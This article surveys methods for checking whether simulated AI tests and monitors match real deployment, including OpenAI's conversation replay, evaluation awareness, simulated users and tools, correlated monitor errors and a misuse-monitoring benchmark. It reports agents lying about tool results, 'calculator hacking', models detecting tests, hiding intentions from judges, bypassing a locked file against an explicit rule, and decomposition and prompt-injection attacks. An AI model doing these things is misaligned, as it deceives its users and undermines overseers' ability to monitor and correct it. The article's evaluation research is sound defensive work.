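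The kinds of harm in the transcripts are the most important summary to compare and the hardest to check. If 1 real transcript in 1,000 contains harm, a held-out set of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no harmful transcripts. Comparing the overall share of harmful transcripts doesn't help much either, because testers deliberately make harm more common in generated scenarios. They need to compare generated harmful transcripts with real ones, which means collecting real incidents separately.

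Gelman and colleagues advise choosing summaries based on what the analyst wants to infer. In one of their examples, models that fitted the sample total badly also estimated the population total poorly, but could be excellent for estimating the median. Likewise, a tester who wants to know whether a monitor catches slow-moving fraud should compare the number of steps between the first suspicious action and the damage in generated and real transcripts, not just the transcripts' length.

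The generator's developers probably shouldn't choose the summaries alone. They will tend to think of features they have already tried to get right, so their choice can itself make the test circular. People who investigate incidents or run the agents every day are more likely to name something the developers missed. They should choose before anyone sees the results. If the developers revise the generator after a failed check, they have used that check's transcripts for fitting and need new ones for the next check.

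### The discriminator test

Testers can also use a classifier's score as a summary, since training shapes the score to separate real transcripts from generated ones as well as possible. In this discriminator test, they mix equal numbers of each, train the classifier on part of the mixture, and measure its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy near 50% means that the classifier could not reliably tell the two apart.

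A separate test set is needed because a flexible classifier can memorise its training transcripts and identify all of them correctly even if both halves came from the same source. Using the data twice would therefore make a good generator fail this check, whereas in the posterior check it lets a bad one pass.

If a classifier accurately separates real from generated transcripts that it wasn't trained on, the two sets differ, but the difference may be trivial. For example, if the generator always writes dates in the same format, the classifier may be able to separate them by that alone. Testers then have to remove that clue and retrain the classifier to find out whether anything more important is wrong.

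Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because a better classifier might have succeeded. The best possible one would call a transcript real whenever the world is more likely than the generator to produce it. If *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the world and the generator produce transcript *x*, its accuracy would be

½ + ½*D*, where *D* = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

*D* is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same transcript.

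Passing a predictive check shows only that the chosen summary revealed no difference between the simulated and real data. Gelman and colleagues checked a model that sorted 93 infants into two types of temperament and got unremarkable p-values of 93% and 74% on two measures of fit. They concluded that this "says nothing about the correctness of the model" and shows only that the values of those measures were reasonable.

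Even the best possible classifier could miss what matters most to a tester. Suppose agents collude in 1 of every 1,000 real transcripts, and the generator never writes about collusion but otherwise matches the real data perfectly. *D* is then 0.001, and the classifier's accuracy is 50.05%. Distinguishing that from 50% by accuracy alone would take nearly 4 million test transcripts. If testers thought to look for collusion directly, they would need only about 3,000 real transcripts for a 95% chance of having at least one case.

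## How closely do simulated deployments and simulated users match real ones?

OpenAI has the records needed to compare simulated with real use on a large scale, and it published such a comparison in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation, which uses as little invented material as possible. The researchers take the openings of real conversations, have an unreleased model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves.

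### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet, add them to the list, and freeze the judge's instructions.
4. For each kind, use the share of replies that the judge flags as the forecast.
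5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour on the list, eleven were about harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and nine were about the model's conduct, such as lying about what its tools had returned. The judge was GPT-5 Thinking.

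Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; the forecasts for earlier models are reconstructions. Williams and colleagues registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when people were already using the model, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with, both of which had made their method look better.

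For nine kinds of harmful content, replay could be compared with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of hard prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Three changes of model gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). In the other 14, replay was right in 8 and the hard prompts in 9, little better than chance.

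Three of the six misses for the hard prompts were on extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not show a change in either direction. Only four of the 13 cases came from the blind forecasts. Replay got all four right, and the hard prompts got two right.

It is much easier to forecast a rate by assuming that it will stay the same as for the previous model. Replay did not beat this method overall. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Replay was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The 8 out of 11 slightly overstates replay's advantage, because a forecast of no change is certain to be wrong in those cases and nobody knows in advance which they will be. But developers mainly want a warning that something is about to change, which a forecast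 of no change can never give.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts include some impressive successes and some bad failures. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
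| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast implied that the problem would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, which made the forecast wrong by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. Williams and colleagues accept that errors as large as the one for calculator hacking limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

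Replay did better at discovering that calculator hacking existed. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour they know of from that period, so this is a single retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour.

The comparison is also partly circular, because the same judge labelled the forecasts and the outcomes. If the judge misses half of all lies about tools, both measured rates will be half their true value and the forecast will look just as accurate. OpenAI had validated its judges for earlier safety reports. But to detect misconduct such as lying, the judges rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and a model that learned to hide its intentions there would lower both rates. The study is therefore good evidence about the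 openings and the simulated environment, but not about whether the judge labels misbehaviour correctly.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the replay environment differs from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on openings from its own deployment. Let *F* be the forecast from GPT-5.2's openings, *R* the rate from GPT-5.4's own openings, and *A* the actual rate. Then

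*F*/*A* = (*F*/*R*) × (*R*/*A*).

The first factor reflects the change in openings, since the model and environment stay the same. The second reflects the change in environment, since the model and the kind of openings stay the same.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replays ran on different software from the live service. They have since fixed this mismatch.

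So a flaw in the simulated surroundings could ruin a forecast even when every opening uses real users' words. A generated scenario also needs an invented opening. The small error from openings is specific to this case, where the old and new conversations came from the same product and were only months apart.

Older conversation openings gave less accurate predictions. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often, where guessing would give 50%. That is surprisingly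 good for data two to three years old, and outsiders can use WildChat without OpenAI's permission.

Public chat data is much less useful for predicting misbehaviour by agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and looked separately at the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. By their raw measure, the prediction errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so the data contains little of the long work with tools in which such misbehaviour occurs.

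Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the judge, the average error for misconduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

They also compared their method with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one language model invents whole situations to test another. GPT-5.4 checked 15 models' replies to 10,000 WildChat openings for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs.

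Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and excessive compliance, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about the rare, serious misconduct that Petri was designed to find. Both scores also follow a similar trend over time, so part of the agreement may reflect the models' ages. Two methods can rank models in the same order and both be wrong about how often the models misbehave.

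### Can models tell a replay from a test?

Real openings also have the advantage of looking less like tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can spoil the results if the model then behaves differently. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from an evaluation, searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and searched that reasoning for any thoughts about how the model was overseen or graded.

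| | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating on tasks | SWE-bench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector calls it an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Reasoning considers oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

In each traditional test, the detector labeled between 98.9% and 100% of records as evaluations. It relied mostly on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mislabeled as evaluations, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, which do resemble tests.

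The match between replay and real use is less surprising given that these replays used GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, so the only new text in each record was one reply from the same model. The result shows that the replay software left no obvious traces, but a different model continuing those conversations might still detect something odd.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected conversations with six models, removed up to nine of the last messages and had other models write replacements. However many messages they replaced, which model had produced the original conversation still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Every model that judged them found those with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. An auditor who replays one company's model on another company's conversations may therefore see differences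 in evaluation awareness that have more to do with style than with testing.

Li and colleagues also found a less extreme gap between tests and real use. They gave 12 models 746 records from tests and real use, and measured how often a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of models, the newest scored highest.

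Both groups asked the models directly. If a model answers honestly, its answer gives an upper limit on what it would detect unprompted, but the question itself may prompt suspicion, and a model could also conceal what it has detected.

Traditional tests were detected almost perfectly, but many of them were public exams or handwritten puzzles, so that result doesn't directly measure generated scenarios. Lim and Neo (2026) made a closer comparison in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut 100 real coding sessions short and had a language model play the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges, steering the agent towards a temptation such as a locked file it needed to edit. A judge compared a sample of the resulting records with other real sessions and picked the more realistic of each pair. The judge picked the continued sessions 42%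 of the time, the untouched originals 43%, and scenarios the same model had written from scratch only 29%.

However, the judge read the real opening along with the invented continuation, and 92% of the variation in scores was between sessions. The scores may therefore mostly measure how realistic the openings were. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the continuations and was also the judge. The researchers also looked for remarks in which the agent wondered whether it was in a test, and found 5 in 900 continuations and 1 in 100 untouched sessions.

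The three agents got round the locked file in 87% to 94% of sessions. This rate doesn't estimate how often agents do so in deployment, because the researchers had put the lock there. The sessions are more informative about the effect of adding an explicit rule against changing read-only files. With that rule in place, two of the agents stopped completely, while the third, Kimi K3, still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions.

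Evaluation awareness can distort tests of monitors as well as tests of agents. In the scheming tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned evaluation in about one record in four, compared with about one in 5,600 in real use. A monitor could do well on the test records by reacting to talk about tests and graders, which it would rarely see in deployment. Agents that suspect a test may also avoid the misconduct the monitor is supposed to catch, so the remaining harmful cases could be unusually clumsy. The available evidence suggests that starting from real openings should help with both problems.

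### Simulated tools

An ordinary chat reply needs little from outside the conversation, but an agent may call hundreds of tools in a single task. Running an unreleased model on live systems would be too dangerous, so Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' outputs, much as GPT-4 did in ToolEmu. They used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to agents.

To check how realistic the results were, they used a discriminator, also built on GPT-5.4. It saw the shared opening of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to say which was real. At first it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time, so it was right in almost nine cases out of ten. The researchers then gave the simulator four aids:

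- the original record of the task, so that a repeated tool call could get its original result;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could actually run commands;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

With all four aids, the discriminator picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. The aids are all external signals, and the simulation became convincing when they left the simulator with less to make up.

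Parity is limited evidence that the simulation was realistic. The discriminator could detect a poor simulation, since it did so at first. But the simulator and the discriminator were the same model with different instructions, so they probably relied on the same information about what a broken server or a failed login looks like. If GPT-5.4 has learned the wrong error message for some program, it may write that message as the simulator and fail to flag it as the discriminator.

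The researchers also tuned the simulator and the discriminator against each other over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the discriminator more accurate. The tuned discriminator is a harder test than an untuned one, but the final score describes only this pair, and the simulator may have learned to avoid only the clues that this discriminator used. A fairer test would freeze the simulator and then train a discriminator based on another company's model, with tasks not used in the tuning.

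Different models produced the two kinds of ending, so the endings can't have been identical, despite the 49.5% result. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the real endings and GPT-5.5 in the simulated ones, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often in most categories. A perfect discriminator could have used such differences to tell the endings apart even if every tool reply had been flawless. This one evidently missed them, so it may have missed faults in the tools too.

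When GPT-5.4 replayed its own earlier tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real rates. This result is stronger evidence because it compares the rates testers want to predict and doesn't rely on a discriminator, although a judge still assigns the labels.

Simulation is easiest when a model replays its own work, because the model will often make the same tool calls as before and the simulator can copy the results from the record. Williams and colleagues say that the original record helps less when a new model takes a very different path. An agent that has found a new way around a restriction has taken such a path, so the simulator has to generate more of what happens next.

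### Simulated users

Deployment simulation uses real users' words, but in most tests of agents a language model plays the user. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated user gets written instructions, such as to return an air purifier, and talks to an agent that can look up and change orders in a database. The agent passes if the database ends up in the right state. In 2026 two groups replaced the simulated users with people.

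Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people in the United States with 31 language models on the same 165 tasks. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people in six respects: its style, how it gave out information, how it dealt with uncertainty, how it reacted to problems, how often the agent succeeded with it, and how it rated the agent afterwards. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0 across the six, while separate groups of people compared with each other averaged 92.7.

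More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent's job easier than people did, perhaps because of how they communicated. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Simulated users also tended to give the important details early and to suggest an alternative when something went wrong, whereas a person might just repeat "Wrong reservation".

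The agent was less successful with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people than it was with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions, since the models did not behave much like people either. A simulated user that is harder for the agent to help is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied fewer tasks but more varied people, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. People then tried those tasks with the same agent.

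| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 451, in one country | Nine groups of about 40 or fewer, in four countries |
| Tasks | 165, retail and airline | 18, retail |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Agent's success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Agent's success with simulated users | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

In the second study, simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard and the moderate ones too easy. On the three hardest tasks, the agent always failed with the simulated user but succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On the tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. In all the countries, simulation also made the easiest tasks look too easy.

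Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 15% has a 44% chance of producing five failures in a row (0.85⁵), which would be recorded as 0% success. With any new set of users, simulated or human, the agent would probably do better on such tasks and, for the same reason, worse on tasks where it had succeeded five times out of five. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, because the agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, so chance alone should have slightly raised its success rate on those tasks. However, that drop was measured on only three tasks.

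The choice of simulated user also affected the score, so a developer could raise it without changing the agent. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An average over all users can also hide large differences between groups. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English, and in 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 points. The simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 20.3 points per difficulty level for the Black Americans and 11.7 for the white Americans. Differences between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

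Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people. With people, the user was usually at fault (62.2%), often because they misunderstood something or did only part of what the instructions asked. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would try to improve how the agent carries out requests, and might not notice how badly it handles unclear ones.

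Simulated users were too polite in both studies, but too talkative only in the first. In the second, people and GPT-4o wrote messages of similar length. The researchers had removed personality descriptions from the instructions and replaced customers' names with codes, which may have made the simulated users plainer.

The two research groups also got different results when they tried to fix the problem with better instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed too much uncertainty, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues only asked GPT-4o to be sparing with politeness. The simulated results moved closer to those of Indian, Kenyan and Black American participants but further from those of white Americans and Nigerians, so a single improved simulated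 user is unlikely to suit everybody.

The participants in both studies were playing the part of customers, and someone who actually wanted a refund might read the details more carefully or lose patience sooner. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 check whether people had played their parts properly, and kept only the conversations it passed. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, six of which a human reviewer would have kept. The filter probably removed some confused or careless users who would have made the agent's job harder, so the true gap between people and simulated users could be larger than they report.

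Neither group tested a monitor, but monitors often depend on what users say. If an agent changes the wrong booking, a sharp objection from the customer is a useful warning. A simulated customer who apologises and suggests something else gives no such warning, which would make the monitor's job harder than in deployment. Complete and polite instructions would make it easier, because they show more clearly what the user authorised. Without comparing simulated users with real ones, as these two groups did, testers can't know which effect is larger.

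### What replay leaves out

Replay avoids most of these problems by keeping the users' real words, but only for one turn, because the new model writes a single reply and the user's reaction to it is unknown. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. It may do so for agents, whose mistakes can build up over a long task.

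Some failures are too rare to appear in a replay. OpenAI says that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million conversations. Sampling risky openings more often and correcting for the oversampling could help, but only if the records contain those openings.

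Williams and colleagues also warn that old conversations may not match what people do with a more capable model or with new tools. People don't ask a model for things they believe it can't do. If a new model can run a company's accounts for a month, its predecessor's records may contain no such request, and replaying them will not show what the new model does with the money. Replaying a single reply in one person's chat also could not have produced the agents' joint attack on Hugging Face.

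## Do other models or human reviewers provide an independent check?

When one model has several roles in a test, as GPT-5.4 did when it was both simulator and discriminator, adding a second model or a person helps only if their mistakes differ from the first model's. Two checks are independent if their errors coincide no more often than they would by chance, and using another company's model doesn't guarantee this.

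### Correlated errors

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, both miss the same case 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. More generally, if each monitor misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two monitors each miss 10% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4% of cases. The second monitor catches only about a third of what the first one missed. Replacing it with a monitor that misses 30% of cases, but independently of the first, would be better, since the pair would miss only 3%.

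Panels of judges have the same problem. If *n* equally accurate judges have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their scores reduces random error as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Five judges correlated at 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Even a thousand such judges would be worth less than 1.7.

Developers have to estimate the correlation from cases where they know the truth, and generated scenarios can make it look far too low. In the invented example with misconduct of types A, B and D, the monitor misses 5% of A, 10% of B and 80% of D, and the generator never writes D. Suppose a second monitor has the same miss rates and, within each type, its misses are independent of the first monitor's.

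| | Generated scenarios | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Each monitor misses | 7% | 43.5% |
| Both miss | 0.55% | 32.3% |
| Correlation between their misses | 0.01 | 0.54 |

A test of whether two monitors fail independently can also be circular. The two monitors look almost perfectly independent in the test but often fail together in deployment, because both are bad at D.

### Self-bias in generated tests

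A generated test may favour the model that made it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured this self-bias in machine translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 passages in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every passage into English, and the model that wrote each passage graded its translations.

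The researchers converted the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best, and defined

self-bias = average rank in the model's own test − average rank in the other models' tests.

A negative number means that the model did better in its own test than in the others'. These are the average ranks:

| Translations by | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
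| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first in the test it made. Claude came last in the other two tests, so its self-bias was 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55. Someone choosing a translation system would have picked a different one depending on which model made the test.

Xu and colleagues then isolated the effect of writing the test by having MetricX-QE, a scoring program unrelated to the three models, grade the translations. They isolated the effect of judging by having the models grade translations of passages that people had written.

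| Self-bias | Wrote the test only | Judged only | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing a test and judging it compound, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Models were more biased when they did both than when they only wrote the test passages. Compared with judging alone, though, only Claude's bias grew when it also wrote the passages. Judging seems to be the larger problem, and replacing the judge leaves a smaller bias from the writing.

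A model gains from writing the passages even when an unrelated program does the grading, and the researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the models wrote each passage together with a reference translation, so they could avoid sentences they were unable to translate. However, the bias persisted when they wrote only the passages. The second is that in Bemba and Aymara, Gemini got stuck repeating phrases in 22.3% of its passages and GPT-4.1 in 5.8%, and each model translated its own repetitive passages better than the other models did.

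The instructions had already asked for varied topics, lengths and styles. To get more variety, the researchers took the 200 passages each model had written in each language and selected the 50 that least resembled that model's other passages. They compared these with a random 50 and with the 50 most repetitive, again using the unrelated scoring program.

| Self-bias from writing the test | Most repetitive 50 | Random 50 | Most varied 50 |
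|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.240 | −0.207 | −0.170 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.296 | −0.240 | −0.195 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.205 | −0.053 | 0.045 |

Filtering removed Claude's bias but reduced Gemini's and GPT-4.1's by only about a fifth compared with random selection. When the models also did the judging, filtering made no significant difference for GPT-4.1. A scenario generator's repetitive patterns are therefore worth filtering out, but the filter can only select from what the generator has written.

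Most scenarios for AI agents are in English, which these models write fluently. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary chat requests and describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.205 in English, almost the same as its −0.218 in Bemba.

The measure also can't detect errors that all three models share, which matters more for oversight. If all three overrate the same kind of bad translation, the error affects a model's rank equally in its own test and in the others', so the subtraction cancels it and self-bias can be zero even when the shared error is large.

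### Similarity between developers' models

Models from different developers share many errors, probably in part because they learn from much of the same text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. It found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, and that language-model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A judge can therefore favour a similar model from another company as well as itself.

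*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) may be more relevant to scenario writing, because it found that different models gave strikingly similar replies even to open-ended requests with many possible good answers. A second generator may therefore miss the same scenarios as the first. All three studies used models that are now old, but newer ones will be more alike if the trend that Goel and colleagues found has continued.

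Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. Jia and colleagues, who built the testbed with the permit-office scenario, compared four judges from three developers. Most pairs of judges agreed on more than 85% of episodes, while two people labelling the same episode agreed 80.0% of the time. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of episodes. All four judges applied the same written criteria, so a mistake in the criteria would make them agree on the wrong label.

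### Cross-generator tests

A direct way to look for a generator's influence is to have a second model write the test again and see whether the results change. Shin, Song and colleagues (2025) did this in *RoleConflictBench* for 13,914 short stories by GPT-4.1. In each story, the narrator has to choose between two roles, for example between comforting a sister who has lost her job and answering colleagues who are waiting for a reply. The test measures whether a model recommends the role with the more urgent demand. A model that always does so scores 0, and choosing at random would score 50, so lower is better.

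The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a second version and ran four models on both.

| Model tested | Stories by GPT-4.1 | Stories by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.06 | 66.25 | −5.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.26 | 73.49 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.53 | 75.49 | −1.04 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.41 | 79.31 | −1.10 |

The order of the models stayed the same, and GPT-4.1 did not come first on its own stories. Shin and colleagues conclude that the test does not favor the model that generated it. But Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by 5.8 points on stories it had written, while no other model's score changed by much more than 1 point. Its lead over GPT-4.1 grew from 1.2 points to 7.2. This did not affect the ranking because Gemini 2.5 Flash was already in first place. With only two generators, the gain could be a coincidence, but the result does not clearly show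 an absence of self-bias.

GPT-4.1 showed no advantage here but a marked one in translation. The most likely reason is that Shin and colleagues did not need a judge to score the results, because each story had a fixed answer based on the urgency levels built into it. When three people compared the urgency of the two situations in 300 stories, their majority verdict matched the label 98% of the time. In the translation study, judging produced more bias than writing. The null result in *MOSAIC-Bench* also fits this explanation, because that test separately checked whether each exploit worked. Fluency probably matters too, since GPT-4.1 writes English stories without the repetition that affected its Bemba.

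The results of the two studies also served different purposes. A bias can leave a ranking unchanged as long as it is smaller than the gaps between models. The three models in the translation study agreed on the order when they ranked three weaker ones. But an evaluator who wants a monitor's miss rate needs the number itself to be accurate, and a bias that doesn't change any ranking can still make that number wrong.

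A cross-generator test also leaves the design unchanged, because both sets of stories came from the same procedure, with the same roles and three levels of urgency. The comparison can reveal a quirk of GPT-4.1's writing, but not a mistake in what Shin and colleagues asked for.

### The misuse-monitoring benchmark

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), a University of Oxford test of monitors, shows how much careful checks can achieve when one model has written nearly everything. It uses about 6,200 records of agents at work, covering two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. For example, one user asks for an email from an IT department, then for a new email account, and continues step by step until the agent has sent stolen financial data to an outsider. In a prompt injection attack,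 the attacker hides the harmful instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email.

The starting material came from earlier benchmarks. The language model Gemma 4 then wrote the agent's turns and made up the tools' replies. Gemma was also the main monitor, so the researchers needed to check whether it did well simply because it had generated the text it was monitoring.

They also ran the monitors' main instructions on nine other models. In the "intent" version, the model rates how malicious the overall purpose of the tasks is, and in the "action" version, it rates the agent's latest action. The table gives the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful record above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5.

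| | Decomposition | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Intent question, Gemma | 0.961 | 0.521 |
| Intent question, other models | 0.941–0.968 | 0.504–0.711 |
| Action question, Gemma | 0.953 | 0.985 |
| Action question, other models | 0.901–0.966 | 0.814–0.992 |

Gemma was never the best monitor of its own records, so familiarity with its own style is unlikely to explain the results. But every monitor read the same records, so, as Pramod and colleagues point out, changing the monitor cannot remove effects that come from the generator. In the decomposition records, Gemma had seen the attacker's goal when it wrote the tools' replies. If this made the replies in harmful records subtly different, all ten models could have used that difference as a clue.

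The table also shows that models from different developers share errors. With the intent question, every model did badly on prompt injection. The harmless records also contained the malicious instruction, but the agent ignored it, so a monitor judging the conversation's content rated both harmful and harmless records as suspicious. Changing the question raised Gemma's score from 0.521 to 0.985, whereas no model scored above 0.711 with the intent question.

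The same thing happened with refusals. The researchers made copies of harmful records in which the agent refuses instead of taking its first harmful action. When given the intent question, nine models flagged between 82% and 99% of these copies, at thresholds meant to give false alarms on about 10% of ordinary harmless records. With the action question they flagged considerably fewer, although most models still flagged more than a quarter. Developers who want independent monitors should therefore vary the instructions as well as the model. Pramod and colleagues also cite Koran and colleagues (2026), who found that combining three diverse monitors brought 2.4 times the gain of combining three copies of one.

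To test for leaked clues, Pramod and colleagues had Gemma rewrite 50 harmful records without seeing the attacker's goal. The monitor had flagged 42 of the originals, and it flagged 40 of the new versions. This is only partly reassuring, because in 34 of those 40 the monitor first flagged a user message, and the user messages were identical in both versions. The experiment therefore tested Gemma's own writing mainly in the few remaining records. In a second experiment, the catch rate rose from 70% to 72% when the researchers hid the user's stated intentions, and to 84% when they also hid the agent's commentary. They accept that the monitors could still be using other clues.

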